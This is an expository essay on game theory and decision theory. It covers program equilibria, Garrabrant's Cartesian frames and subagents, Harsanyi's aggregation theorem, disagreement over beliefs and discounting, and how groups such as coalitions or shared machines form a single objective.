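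Neither program has to wait for the other, because each compares texts rather than actions. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows what can go wrong when commitments depend on actions instead. If two players both commit to copying the other's action, nothing determines whether they both cooperate or both defect. If one commits to copying and the other to doing the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments. Similarly, two shops cannot both keep a promise to undercut the other's price by $50. Making each player's action depend on the other's commitment, as Gilbert and Velleman do for conversations, avoids these problems.

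Velleman considered a rule like Match and rejected it for people, because someone might use the same words with a different meaning. A shared programming language removes that worry, but if Ben adds a harmless comment to his program, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle for this kind of reason. They study programs that run the other player's program instead of comparing texts. Such programs respond in the same way to any two programs that behave alike.

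Tennenholtz also proves that, for any number of players, a program equilibrium can carry out any plan in which the players choose or randomise separately and each gets at least as much as the others could hold them down to. Everyone submits a program that lists each player's part in the plan and a punishment for each player who might submit something else. Repeated games have similar results, known as *folk theorems*, but here the players meet only once.

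For two players, Kalai and colleagues go further by using the commitments to run a joint lottery as well. In one of their games, if one player fights and the other gives way, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. Each gets 2 if both fight and 0 if both give way. Tossing a coin to decide who gives way gives each player 5 on average, but they may not trust each other's coins. Instead, each can name heads or tails, with an agreement that one particular player fights if the answers match and the other fights if they differ. If either player picks at random, the lottery is fair whatever the other picks. The commitments are also voluntary, since either player may decline and play the original game.

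### Coordinated but not united

A pair of matching programs meets two of the three tests of unity, coverage and execution. A joint plan determines what both players do, and neither can back out after submitting. But each player keeps their original aims. Ana still most wants to defect while Ben cooperates, and she submits Match only because she cannot arrange that. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a divorcing couple who each hire a lawyer known to cooperate only with lawyers of the same type. The lawyers reach a settlement even though the couple still go through with the divorce.

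The general theorem also shows that commitment does little to determine which goal the players pursue. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ana and Ben could submit programs under which she always cooperates and he cooperates three times out of four. She then averages 6 and he averages 8.5. Neither gains by submitting a different program, because the punishment would leave whoever switched with at most 6. A team that wanted the highest average payoff would reject this plan, because full cooperation gives 8 each.

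Even in High/Low, where Ana and Ben already want the same thing, committing through programs does not guarantee the better result. Suppose both submit a program that chooses Low if the two texts match and otherwise chooses High with probability one third. Each gets 1, and a player who alone submits a different program gets at most 2/3, so this is an equilibrium, even though both would do better if they committed to High.

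The difference also matters when something happens that the commitment does not cover. Suppose that after the programs have run, Ana can give up 1 unit of payoff to bring Ben 5. She would do it without further agreement if they had formed a team to maximise their total payoff, but if they have only exchanged programs, she has no reason to do it unless Ben offers her something in return.

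## Can one mathematical definition cover both a committed agent and a team member?

Once Ana submits a program, she can no longer do some things she could do before. If she joins a team instead, she decides only part of what the team does. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes both situations with one mathematical relation. Ana is a *subagent* of her earlier self when she commits to a program, and a subagent of the team when she joins one. The larger agent in each case is the *superagent*. The definition depends only on what each agent can do, whereas some other theories define subagents by their preferences.

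### Frames and translations

A *Cartesian frame* is a decision table whose entries are worlds instead of utilities. The rows are the agent's options, the columns are the environments it might face, and each entry is the world that results. In symbols, a frame over a set of worlds *W* is

$$C=(A,E,\cdot),\qquad \cdot:A\times E\to W$$

where *A* is the set of options, *E* is the set of environments and *a* · *e* is the world that results from option *a* in environment *e*.

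The name "Cartesian frame" alludes to Descartes, who drew a sharp line between the mind and the world outside it. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* treats the line between agent and environment as one way of dividing up a situation, and other ways may work as well. In a football match, we can treat one team as the agent and the other team and the pitch as its environment. We can also treat a single player as the agent, in which case the player's teammates are part of the environment too.

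Suppose a driver is choosing a way home in winter:

| | Dry | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | on time | late |
| Main road | on time | late |
| Country road | early | stuck |

The motorway and the main road lead to the same world in any weather, so their rows in this table are identical and we can merge them. Two frames are *equivalent*, written *C* ≃ *D*, if they become the same table once we merge identical rows and identical columns and ignore the labels. Whether two rows are identical depends on how finely we describe the worlds. If we also included the view from the car, the rows for the two roads would differ.

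To compare two agents, we need a way to let one act in place of the other. Let *C* = (*A*, *E*, ·) and *D* = (*B*, *F*, ⋆) be frames over the same worlds. A *morphism* from *C* to *D* is a pair of functions, *g* from *A* to *B* and *h* from *F* to *E*, such that

$$g(a)\star f=a\cdot h(f)\quad\text{for all }a\in A,\ f\in F$$

The function *g* translates each option in *C* into an option in *D*, and *h* translates each environment in *D* into an environment in *C*. The equation means that, for any option in *C* and any environment in *D*, we get the same world whether we translate the option and use *D*'s table or translate the environment and use *C*'s.

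*C* is a subagent of *D*, written *C* ◃ *D*, if the morphisms from *C* to *D* between them reach every environment in *C*:

$$C\triangleleft D\iff\text{for every }e\in E\text{ there are }f\in F\text{ and }(g,h):C\to D\text{ with }e=h(f)$$

In other words, we can describe any situation the smaller agent is in as one where the larger agent faces some environment *f* and the smaller agent's choice helps determine what the larger agent does.

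A single morphism is not always enough to make one agent a subagent of another. Suppose a second driver has the same three roads but might also meet ice, in which case every road ends in a crash. One morphism from her frame to the first driver's matches each road, dry weather and snow to itself and leaves out ice. But the first driver's table contains no crashes, so no morphism can reach her ice column, and she is not his subagent.

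The definition allows a different translation for each environment. A committed agent needs only one, but a team member usually needs several, because what her choice does for the team depends on what the others are doing.

### Deleting rows

To commit, in this theory, is to keep some options and give up the rest. *C* is an *additive subagent* of *D* if there are sets *X* ⊆ *Y* and *Z*, and a function *f* from *Y* × *Z* to *W*, such that

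$$C\simeq(X,Z,f),\qquad D\simeq(Y,Z,f)$$

with *f* restricted to *X* in the case of *C*. Both agents face the environments in *Z*, but the committed one has only the options in *X*.

If the first driver renounces the country road, he deletes the bottom row. We can then translate each remaining road and each kind of weather into itself, and this one morphism covers both columns. The two remaining rows are identical, so they merge. He can still choose between two roads, but nothing in the table depends on which one he takes.

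An agent that commits to a complete policy always ends up with one row, so it has nothing left to decide. Whoever picked that row made the decision earlier.

*Committing, Assuming, Externalizing, and Internalizing* also defines a commitment to a result. If the driver commits to not getting stuck, he keeps exactly the options that avoid it in every environment. He gives up the country road, although it would have got him home early in dry weather.

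The kind of change a precommitment makes depends on what we count as part of the agent. Take again the person who chooses High or Low on Monday and on Tuesday, and suppose the worlds record both choices. As a whole person, she has four policies and one environment. If she disables Tuesday's Low button, she loses two of the four rows, so she has made a commitment. Monday's slice of her chooses only Monday's action, and Tuesday's action is part of that slice's environment. For Monday's slice, disabling the button deletes a column. The theory calls this *assuming*, because she can now assume that Tuesday's choice will be High.

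### Moving the line between agent and environment

*Externalizing* moves part of the agent's choice into its environment. *C* is a *multiplicative subagent* of *D* if there are sets *X*, *Y* and *Z*, and a function *f* from *X* × *Y* × *Z* to *W*, such that

$$C\simeq(X,\;Y\times Z,\;f),\qquad D\simeq(X\times Y,\;Z,\;f)$$

The larger agent chooses both *x* and *y*, while the smaller one chooses only *x* and has to treat *y* as part of its environment. *Internalizing* does the reverse and gives the agent control of something that was part of its environment.

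Garrabrant (2020), in *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors*, imagines two players who can each press a button that destroys the Earth. Let the players be Ana and Ben, and suppose that nobody else can press it. Ana's frame is

| | Ben presses | Ben does not press |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana presses** | destruction | destruction |
| **Ana does not press** | destruction | survival |

The pair has four options and only one environment:

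| The pair's option | Result |
|---|---|
| Both press | destruction |
| Only Ana presses | destruction |
| Only Ben presses | destruction |
| Neither presses | survival |

Here *x* is Ana's choice, *y* is Ben's, and *Z* has a single member. Ana needs two translations. If Ben presses, her two options amount to "both press" and "only Ben presses" for the pair. If he does not, they amount to "only Ana presses" and "neither presses". Each translation covers one of her columns, so she is a subagent of the pair. The pair's first three rows merge, which leaves one option that guarantees destruction and one that guarantees survival, while Ana alone can guarantee only destruction.

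Externalizing can also divide one person. Suppose Ana can cook one of three recipes or eat at one of two restaurants, which gives her five options. If we externalize the choice between cooking and going out, the remaining part of her needs a policy for both cases, such as "the soup if I cook, the Italian place if I go out". There are 3 × 2 = 6 such policies, so this part has more options than Ana does, but it controls less because it cannot decide whether she cooks.

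A person's later self is a team member in the same sense. For Tuesday's slice, Monday's choice is a circumstance. If she has forgotten it, her options are High and Low. If she remembers it, she has four options, which are always High, always Low, the same as Monday, and the opposite of Monday. Both versions of Tuesday's slice satisfy the definition. Combining the remembering slice's four options with Monday's two gives eight rows, but these produce only four distinct worlds, so they merge into the original table. The whole person's frame therefore doesn't determine whether her later self remembers Monday's choice.

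### Every subagent is a member of a restricted team

A definition broad enough to cover commitment and team membership might also let in relations that have nothing to do with either. The first decomposition theorem excludes this. If ◃₊ stands for "is an additive subagent of" and ◃ₓ for "is a multiplicative subagent of", it states that

$$C\triangleleft D\iff\text{there is a frame }T\text{ with }C\triangleleft_{\times}T\text{ and }T\triangleleft_{+}D$$

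So every subagent is a member of a team *T*, and *T* is the larger agent after it has made a commitment. Either the commitment or the team membership may be trivial. For example, the driver gives up a road but has no teammates.

To prove it, suppose that *C* is a subagent of *D*. Let *M* be the set of all morphisms from *C* to *D*, and write *g*ₘ and *h*ₘ for the two functions that make up a morphism *m*.

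1. Make a new table with options *A* and environments *M* × *F*, in which option *a* and environment (*m*, *f*) lead to the world *g*ₘ(*a*) ⋆ *f*. By the equation for morphisms, this is the same world as *a* · *h*ₘ(*f*), so every column of the new table is a column of *C*. Because *C* is a subagent of *D*, the morphisms reach every environment in *E*, so every column of *C* also appears in the new table. The two tables differ only by duplicate columns, which makes them equivalent.
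2. Let *T* be the table that keeps only those rows of *D* that have the form *g*ₘ(*a*) for some *m* and *a*. We get *T* from *D* by deleting rows, so *T* is an additive subagent of *D*.
3. Label the rows of *T* with pairs (*a*, *m*). Every row has at least one label, and a row with several labels is just a set of duplicates, so *T* is equivalent to a table with options *A* × *M* and environments *F*.
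4. *C* is now equivalent to a table with options *A* and environments *M* × *F*, while *T* has options *A* × *M* and environments *F*, and the worlds are the same. This is the definition of a multiplicative subagent, with *A*, *M* and *F* in place of *X*, *Y* and *Z*.

For the converse, committed agents and team members are both subagents. One translation is enough for a committed agent, while a team member needs one for each thing the rest of the team might do. If *C* is a subagent of *T* and *T* is a subagent of *D*, then *C* is a subagent of *D*, because we can apply one translation after the other.

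In the proof, the choice of a morphism from *M* takes the place of the teammates' choices. *M* need not correspond to actual people, and *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* acknowledges that the division into two steps feels more natural in some cases than in others. In its example of a natural case, a group of children decide whether to play baseball or football against another group. They choose football, and then each child plays.

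For example, suppose two children each have three options in football and two in baseball, and the other group has five policies.

| Agent | Options | Environments | Cells in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pair before choosing a game | 9 + 4 = 13 | 5 | 65 |
| The pair committed to football | 9 | 5 | 45 |
| One child playing football | 3 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 45 |

The pair's options before the choice are the sum of its football options and its baseball options, so the pair committed to football is an additive subagent. Its football options are the product of the two children's options, so each child is a multiplicative subagent. Committing to football removes 20 cells, while going from the pair to one child removes none and only moves the other child's three options from the rows to the columns. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* describes an additive subagent as having fewer options and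 a multiplicative one as having less refined options.

On this account, someone who precommits starts as the superagent and becomes the subagent, which is a smaller agent. Team formation is the reverse, because the members start as subagents and create the larger superagent.

### When two agents are subagents of each other

"Smaller" and "larger" can mislead here, however. Suppose Ana may choose cake or pie for dessert, or leave the decision to Ben:

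| | Ben would pick cake | Ben would pick pie |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana picks cake** | cake | cake |
| **Ana picks pie** | pie | pie |
| **Ana lets Ben decide** | cake | pie |

Together, Ana and Ben choose between cake and pie. Their table has two rows and one column. Ana is a subagent of the pair because she is a member of it.

Now suppose that Ana commits to never leaving the decision to Ben. This deletes the bottom row of her table. The two columns are then identical, so they merge, leaving a table with two rows, cake and pie, and one column. This is the same table that the pair had. Since Ana reached it by deleting a row, the pair's frame is also a subagent of hers.

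Each frame is therefore a subagent of the other, but they are not equivalent, because only Ana's original table contains an option whose result depends on Ben. Ana can become an agent with full control over dessert either by joining with Ben or by giving up an option, and the two resulting frames are indistinguishable.

Letting Ben decide is rather like tossing a coin to choose between the other two rows. One informal conjecture is that two different finite frames can be subagents of each other only if we can turn one into the other by adding and removing rows of roughly this kind. The conjecture fails for infinite frames.

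### Why the members' tables do not determine the team's

If Ana and Ben each write down their own frame, we might expect to be able to work out what they could do together. With the button we cannot, because somebody else might also be able to press it. In that case the pair's table has a second column:

| | Nobody else presses | Somebody else presses |
|---|---|---|
| Both press | destruction | destruction |
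| Only Ana presses | destruction | destruction |
| Only Ben presses | destruction | destruction |
| Neither presses | survival | destruction |

Ana's own table is the same as before, once we merge its columns. Either someone else presses and nothing she does matters, or no one else does and the result is up to her. But with a third person involved, Ana and Ben together can no longer guarantee survival. If we merge the first three rows of the pair's table, it is equivalent to Ana's own, so joining with Ben gives her no additional power over the outcomes these worlds distinguish.

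*Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* gives a general method for combining two members, the *tensor product*. If one member has the frame (*A*, *E*, ·) and the other has (*B*, *F*, ⋆), the team's options are all pairs (*a*, *b*). The environments are harder to find, because each member's choice is part of the other's environment. An environment for the team has to specify what the second member faces for each choice by the first, and what the first member faces for each choice by the second. It is a pair of functions, *g* from *A* to *F* and *h* from *B* to *E*, that agree about which world results:

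$$b\star g(a)=a\cdot h(b)\quad\text{for all }a\in A,\ b\in B$$

Suppose Jack, Kate and Luke vote on whether to hold a party, and each world records who voted for it. Jack and Kate each have two options and four environments. There are 16 functions of each type and hence 256 pairs, but only two pairs satisfy the equation, one for Luke voting for the party and one for him voting against it. Jack and Kate's team therefore has four options and two environments, as expected.

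The method breaks down if the worlds record only whether the party happens. Under majority rule, Jack's table then becomes

| | Others both vote against | Others split | Others both vote for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jack votes for** | no party | party | party |
| **Jack votes against** | no party | no party | party |

In a stranger system, a coin toss decides whether the majority rules or one of the three voters decides alone. Jack's table still has the same three columns, because there may be no party however he votes, his vote may decide, or there may be a party however he votes. Kate's table doesn't change either. But under majority rule Jack and Kate can guarantee a party by both voting for it, whereas under the coin-toss system Luke may get to decide alone and vote against it. We can't tell from the members' tables which system they are in. The tensor product includes every environment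 that is consistent with both tables, so it gives the right answer for the coin-toss system but includes too many environments for majority rule.

Garrabrant handles this by letting us delete columns from the combined table, as long as we can still recover each member's own frame from the remaining columns. For the two players with the button, this leaves two possible teams, one with a third person and one without. To choose between them, we need to know something about the situation that isn't in the members' tables.

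The tensor product also fails if the members' powers overlap. Suppose one member can guarantee a party and another can prevent it. The team would then have an option in which both use their powers. No world could result from that option, so the combined table has no columns.

Commitments lose information too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the two suspects, let the worlds be Ana's payoffs. If she has committed to staying quiet, her only row is 2 and 0, depending on whether Ben stays quiet or informs. If she has committed to informing, it is 3 and 1. Combining these two committed versions of Ana gives a table with four columns:

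| | Ben stays quiet | Ben informs | Ben copies Ana | Ben does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana stays quiet** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Ana informs** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If Ben cannot see what Ana does, the last two columns don't belong in the table. But each committed version of Ana has only one option, so we can't tell from either version's table whether Ben responds to what she does. Garrabrant lists seven tables that fit both versions, including one in which Ben always either copies Ana or does the opposite.

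In the column where Ben copies Ana, she does better by staying quiet. We can similarly represent a perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem as a column, and in that column taking one box is better. If we instead label the columns "full" and "empty", taking both boxes is better in each. Both tables are legitimate frames, so one-boxers and two-boxers can use the theory to state their disagreement clearly, but it does not settle which side is right.

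### What the tables leave out

*Cartesian Frames* names probability and utility as missing from the theory. Utility is easier to add. If we replace each world with the utilities that the players assign to it, the result is an ordinary game, as *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* notes. In High/Low, for example, the world in which both players choose High becomes a payoff of 2 for each.

Without utilities, the definition doesn't distinguish a teammate from the weather. The walker with the umbrella could internalize the rain, and the result would be a superagent that chooses both whether to take the umbrella and whether it rains. *Cartesian Frames Definitions* includes a frame with one option for every world and a single environment, so its agent picks which world happens. Every agent is a subagent of this one. Two enemies who have never met are therefore both parts of a larger agent, so being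 a subagent is no evidence of sharing an aim. Of the three tests of unity, a frame addresses only coverage, not ranking or execution.

Adding utilities and probabilities still does not explain why anyone would commit. Suppose an agent gives each environment *z* a probability *p*(*z*) that does not depend on what it does. If it deletes rows, so that only the options in *X* remain out of the options in *Y*, then

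$$\max_{x\in X}\sum_z p(z)\,u(f(x,z))\;\le\;\max_{y\in Y}\sum_z p(z)\,u(f(y,z))$$

because every option in *X* is also in *Y*. An agent that would have picked its best row anyway can't gain by deleting others. Commitment pays for Ulysses because his later self would pick a bad row. It pays in the game of Chicken because the other driver sees the commitment and swerves, which changes the probabilities of the columns. A frame with rows deleted shows neither of these effects.

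We could put the second effect into a frame by making "commit publicly to going straight" one of the rows and "swerve only if she has committed" one of the columns. In that column, committing is worth 1 to her and going straight without a commitment is worth −10. But the commitment is then an ordinary option in one table, so we don't need a relation between two tables to explain why she makes it.

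Probability raises a further difficulty. We can require that option *a* and environment *e* lead to the world *a* · *e* with certainty, but many probability distributions meet this requirement. To choose one, we have to decide whether the probability of an environment may depend on the agent's option, and evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about this.

Frames are also poorly suited to uncertainty about mathematics. A frame contains worlds that will never occur, and its agent picks a row for all of them at once, much as an updateless agent does. This works for uncertainty about a coin toss. But a distant digit of π is the same in every possible world, so if someone hasn't calculated it yet, her uncertainty isn't about which world she is in. Extending frames to such cases is an open problem.

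A later paper, *Global SEU representations* (2025), approaches some of these gaps from the standard theory of expected utility, for which the statistician Leonard Savage gave axioms in 1954. That theory has no natural way to represent the same agent facing several decision problems, or facing one problem with different levels of awareness. The paper connects an agent's decisions across problems using category theory, the branch of mathematics that the term "morphism" comes from. It does not build on Cartesian frames, and because it studies a single agent, it does not address teams, in which many agents face one problem.

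*Coherent Care* pairs a set of available actions with a subjective state, which can include the agent's probabilities and utilities. The state can also limit which actions are available, an idea the paper credits to Herrmann's *Naturalizing Agency*. A frame takes its rows as given, so it cannot represent such a limit, though Ulysses' problem depends on one.

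## Where does a team's single objective come from when members disagree?

The teams in Marschak and Radner's theory start with a shared objective. When the two suspects in the Prisoner's Dilemma formed a team, they chose to maximize the sum of their payoffs, though it was not obvious why. In 1955, John Harsanyi proved that if a group maximizes expected utility and adopts every preference that all its members share, its objective must be a weighted sum of their utilities.

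### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to outcomes. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its three conditions:

1. Each member's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The group's ranking satisfies them too.
3. If every member finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, so does the group. If at least one of them also strictly prefers A, so does the group.

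Economists call the third condition a *Pareto* principle. Given all three, there are positive weights *w*ᵢ such that the group ranks lotteries by the expected value of

$$U(x)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(x)$$

where *u*ᵢ(*x*) is member *i*'s utility for outcome *x*.

A holiday can illustrate the idea of the proof. Ana and Ben have four choices:

| | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | 0 |
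| Sea | 10 | 0 |
| Mountains | 0 | 10 |
| City | 6 | 3 |

A lottery with a 60% chance of the sea, a 30% chance of the mountains and a 10% chance of staying home is worth 6 to Ana and 3 to Ben, exactly like the city. Both are indifferent between the lottery and the city, so the pair must be indifferent too. Let the pair's utility be 0 for home, *s* for the sea and *m* for the mountains. Because the pair maximizes expected utility,

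$$U(\text{city})=0.6s+0.3m=\tfrac{s}{10}\cdot 6+\tfrac{m}{10}\cdot 3$$

This is a weighted sum of Ana's 6 and Ben's 3, and the same weights work for any other destination. (If a destination is too good to match with such a lottery, we can first mix it with staying home.) The weights are positive because Ana prefers the sea to home and Ben doesn't mind either way, so *s* must be above 0. The same reasoning applies to *m*. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use the same idea to give a general proof, and note that Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a group that only slightly violates the Pareto principle still has an objective close to a weighted sum.

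The theorem does not determine the weights. We could double all of Ana's utilities and halve her weight without changing any choice, so "equal weights" means nothing until we fix the scales. Peitler and Schlag suggest setting each member's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, then adding. But the result depends on which options we include. In an example they take from economist David Pearce, someone must choose between two outcomes for five children. In the first, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. In the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If we scale utilities using only these two outcomes, the first scores 4 and the second scores 1. If we also include outcomes in which one of the healthy children dies instead, an extra toy adds almost nothing to the score and the second outcome scores higher. Both ways of scaling satisfy Harsanyi's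 conditions.

Harsanyi saw his theorem as a defence of utilitarianism. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that his utilities represent preferences between lotteries and may not measure well-being. Greaves replies that the word "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory supplied one, so the disagreement is about words. A team that only needs to rank its plans can leave the question open.

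### Members with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that all members agree on the probabilities. Suppose instead that Ana thinks the chance of rain is 60% and Ben thinks it is 40%. The pair must choose between giving Ana one unit of utility if it rains and giving her half a unit for certain. Ana prefers the bet on rain and Ben is indifferent, so the pair must prefer the bet and therefore assign rain a probability above one half. Now suppose they face the same choice about a reward for Ben. He prefers the certain half unit and Ana is indifferent, so the pair's probability must be below one half. No single probability works for both choices. The pair can avoid the contradiction only by giving one member's utility no weight and adopting the other's beliefs.

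Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, credits Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser, and Philippe Mongin, with the general result that if members disagree about probabilities, a group that maximizes expected utility and respects unanimity must have a dictator. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) states the result with a further condition, that the members also disagree about tastes. The two walkers with one umbrella had the same utilities, so they could average their probabilities without overruling any choice they agreed on.

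If members have vague beliefs, so that each has a set of plausible probabilities, and are willing to leave some options unranked, the group can respect everyone as long as the sets overlap. But Nakamura considers members who also find some probabilities more plausible than others. The group must then ignore somebody, even if the members differ only slightly, unless there is one probability distribution that every member finds most plausible.

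Another response is to question whether a group should always respect unanimity. Suppose that under a proposed reform, Ana will gain 30 and Ben will lose 70 if the economy grows, while Ana will lose 70 and Ben will gain 30 if it shrinks. Ana is 80% sure that it will grow and Ben is 80% sure that it will shrink. Each expects to gain 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10, so both support the reform, although together they are certain to lose 40. Economists call this *spurious unanimity*, since the members agree on the reform only because they disagree about the facts. Greaves mentions an argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people are the final authority on their own tastes, but that their beliefs about the world don't deserve the same deference.

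*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) avoids the impossibility by limiting the Pareto principle to cases where members have the same tastes. In its example, two politicians would each gain 30 from a reform in one state of the world and lose 70 in the other. They assign the good state probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, so they expect to lose 10 and 40 respectively. Both therefore oppose the reform, and the group can respect their agreement.

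### Letting influence follow predictions

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) keeps the Pareto principle but drops the requirement that the group share one set of beliefs. Critch imagines two parties, such as companies or countries, choosing a policy for a machine that will act for both. They know each other's beliefs and have already learned what they can from each other, but they still disagree.

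A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy is better for both parties. Critch shows that, if the machine can randomize between policies, the Pareto optimal ones are those that maximize

$$w_1E_1[U_1]+w_2E_2[U_2]$$

for some weights. Each party's expected utility uses that party's own beliefs. Once the machine has observed *o*, its remaining choices must maximize

$$w_1P_1(o)\,E_1[U_1\mid o]+w_2P_2(o)\,E_2[U_2\mid o]$$

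Here *P*₁(*o*) and *P*₂(*o*) are the probabilities that the parties gave to the observation in advance. Influence shifts toward whoever predicted better. If the parties start with equal weights and gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to what happened, their weights become 3 to 1. After ten such observations, they are 59,049 to 1. If the parties always agree about probabilities, the weights never change, and the machine follows Harsanyi's rule.

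In Critch's main example, two people, whom we can call Ana and Ben, share a robot that will look at a cake and then divide it between them. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Ana is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Ben is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot gives Ana the whole cake when it looks red and Ben the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is better than the 20 from getting half a cake for certain.

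No robot with fixed weights gives them both 27. A robot with equal weights always splits the cake, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. If one person has more than two thirds of the weight, that person gets the whole cake whatever its colour. Under Critch's rule, weights that start equal become 9 to 1 in Ana's favour once the cake looks red, so she gets all of it.

In effect, Ana and Ben have made a bet, which both of them prefer to splitting when they choose the policy. Someone who wants groups to ignore spurious unanimity will object that the bet produces 30 units of utility, whatever the colour, when splitting would have produced 40. But Critch is asking what the parties would agree to, and if they cannot agree on a policy, they may end up building competing machines.

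A single agent with strange beliefs might also follow the resulting policy. Such an agent would think that a hidden coin toss had decided both how the world works and what is worth wanting, so that either Ana is right about the world and her aims are the correct ones, or Ben is right and his are. Critch acknowledges that philosophers usually consider it a mistake to mix facts and values in this way. The pair then passes the test of ranking, but only when treated as an agent with beliefs that neither member holds.

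The parties still have to agree on the initial weights. Pareto optimality doesn't settle them, because a policy that ignores Ben completely is also Pareto optimal. If Ben has seen something that Ana has not, she would do better to buy his information than to bet against him. Each may also gain by misreporting beliefs or exaggerating what they could get without a deal.

### Members with different time preferences

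The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv found a similar conflict among people who discount the future at different rates. Suppose Ana and Ben receive the same payoffs, and as a pair they value each payoff at the average of their individual valuations. For each period of delay, Ana multiplies a payoff's value by 0.9 and Ben by 0.5.

| Delay | Ana | Ben | Average | Ratio to previous period |
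|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 period | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 periods | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 periods | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.427 | 0.81 |

Ana and Ben each discount at a constant rate, but the pair does not, so by Strotz's theorem it will not always keep to its plans. Suppose the pair can take 7.3 next period or 10 the period after. It now values the earlier payoff at 0.70 × 7.3 = 5.11 and the later one at 0.53 × 10 = 5.3, so it plans to wait. When the next period comes, it values the earlier payoff at 7.3 and the later one at 0.70 × 10 = 7, so it takes the 7.3.

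Ana has always wanted to wait, and Ben never has. Ben's preference had little effect on the plan because both payoffs were so far away that he hardly cared about either. The pair now needs some form of precommitment, although neither would need it alone.

The pair could be consistent by using a constant discount factor of 0.7, but it would sometimes overrule both members. Suppose an investment pays 47 now, costs 140 next period and pays 100 the period after. It is worth 47 − 126 + 81 = 2 to Ana and 47 − 70 + 25 = 2 to Ben, so both want it. With a factor of 0.7, it is worth 47 − 98 + 49 = −2, so the pair turns it down. Jackson and Yariv proved that whenever members discount differently, a consistent group that respects unanimity must follow one member alone.

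Their result assumes that the group judges the future in the same way at every date. If the members' weights can change over time, the pair can keep to its original plan by weighting Ana and Ben 9 to 5 after one period, the ratio in which they cared about that period at the start. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) similarly concludes that the rewards of artificial agents serving several objectives have to depend on the past as well as the present situation. But Ana's weight grows to about 357 times Ben's after ten periods. Ben may have accepted this at the start, when he cared little about such a distant time, but he will have good reason to renegotiate when it comes.

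Peitler and Schlag apply the same methods to the successive selves of one person. Consider again the person who can take 6 at time 1 or 10 at time 2, and gives half weight to any later reward. Assume that no self cares about past rewards. If we include getting nothing as a third option and scale each self's utilities from 0 to 1, we get:

| | Take the 6 | Wait for the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Self at time 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
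| Self at time 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Self at time 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1.6** | **2.83** |

Waiting is therefore best for the team of selves, even though the self at time 1 disagrees. Gold's account of self-control needs an answer to what a person over time wants, and this is one possible answer. It assumes that the self at time 2 gets nothing from having enjoyed the 6. The same assumption makes the rule recommend consuming more and more as life goes on, because selves look forward to later pleasures but don't value past ones. Peitler and Schlag leave open whether the assumption is plausible.

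### Why should the loser keep the deal?

In 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that a weighted sum of utilities is too inflexible to hold a group together. Suppose Ana and Ben each want as much cake as possible, and each additional slice is worth as much to them as the last. A joint agent that maximizes the weighted sum of their utilities will give all the cake to whoever's utility has more weight. If the weights are equal, the agent is indifferent to how the cake is divided, and the slightest incentive could lead it to give everything to one of them.

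They could toss a coin for the cake, but an agent that maximizes expected utility never prefers a toss to both of its possible results. A group that prefers the toss because it is fair violates the independence axiom. The group must then stick to its plan after learning the result, like the woman who planned to gamble if she got through the draw. This is harder for a group, because whoever loses the toss gets nothing from keeping the agreement.

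Members may also lie about their utilities. A weighted sum requires everyone's utilities, and usually the only way to learn them is to ask. Ngo therefore suggests that members agree on an *incentive-compatible* procedure, meaning one in which each member does best by being honest. In the best-known example, one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. If Ana cuts it into two pieces that she values equally, she is sure to get half by her own standards, and Ben does best to take whichever piece he prefers.

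The cutter can gain by acting strategically even in this simple procedure. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla, Ana likes only chocolate, and she knows that Ben likes both equally. She can put all the vanilla and a crumb of chocolate in one piece. Ben will take that piece because it is slightly bigger, leaving Ana almost all the chocolate. Ben still loses nothing by taking part, since his piece is worth at least half the cake to him.

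Members could also put each person in charge of one type of decision, draw lots to see who decides, vote, let one member choose who decides, or give everyone a veto and rely on contracts to get past it. Ngo recommends bargaining over procedures rather than outcomes, because a procedure can deal with unforeseen problems. But good procedures are hard to design, and a group that follows one may have no beliefs or goals of its own. Ngo's tentative solution, *coalitional agency*, would use prediction markets to form the group's beliefs, auctions to choose its actions and votes to set its goals.

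In an earlier post, *Coalitional agency*, Ngo asks what could make such agreements binding without outside enforcement. Ngo suggests that someone who breaks her past self's commitments has no reason to expect her future self to keep the ones she makes now. All her selves gain from being able to trust each other, so many agents might settle on a norm of keeping commitments. The post offers this as a hope rather than a result. The idea also faces the objection raised against Gauthier, that the present self would do even better with a rule of keeping every commitment except the one due today.

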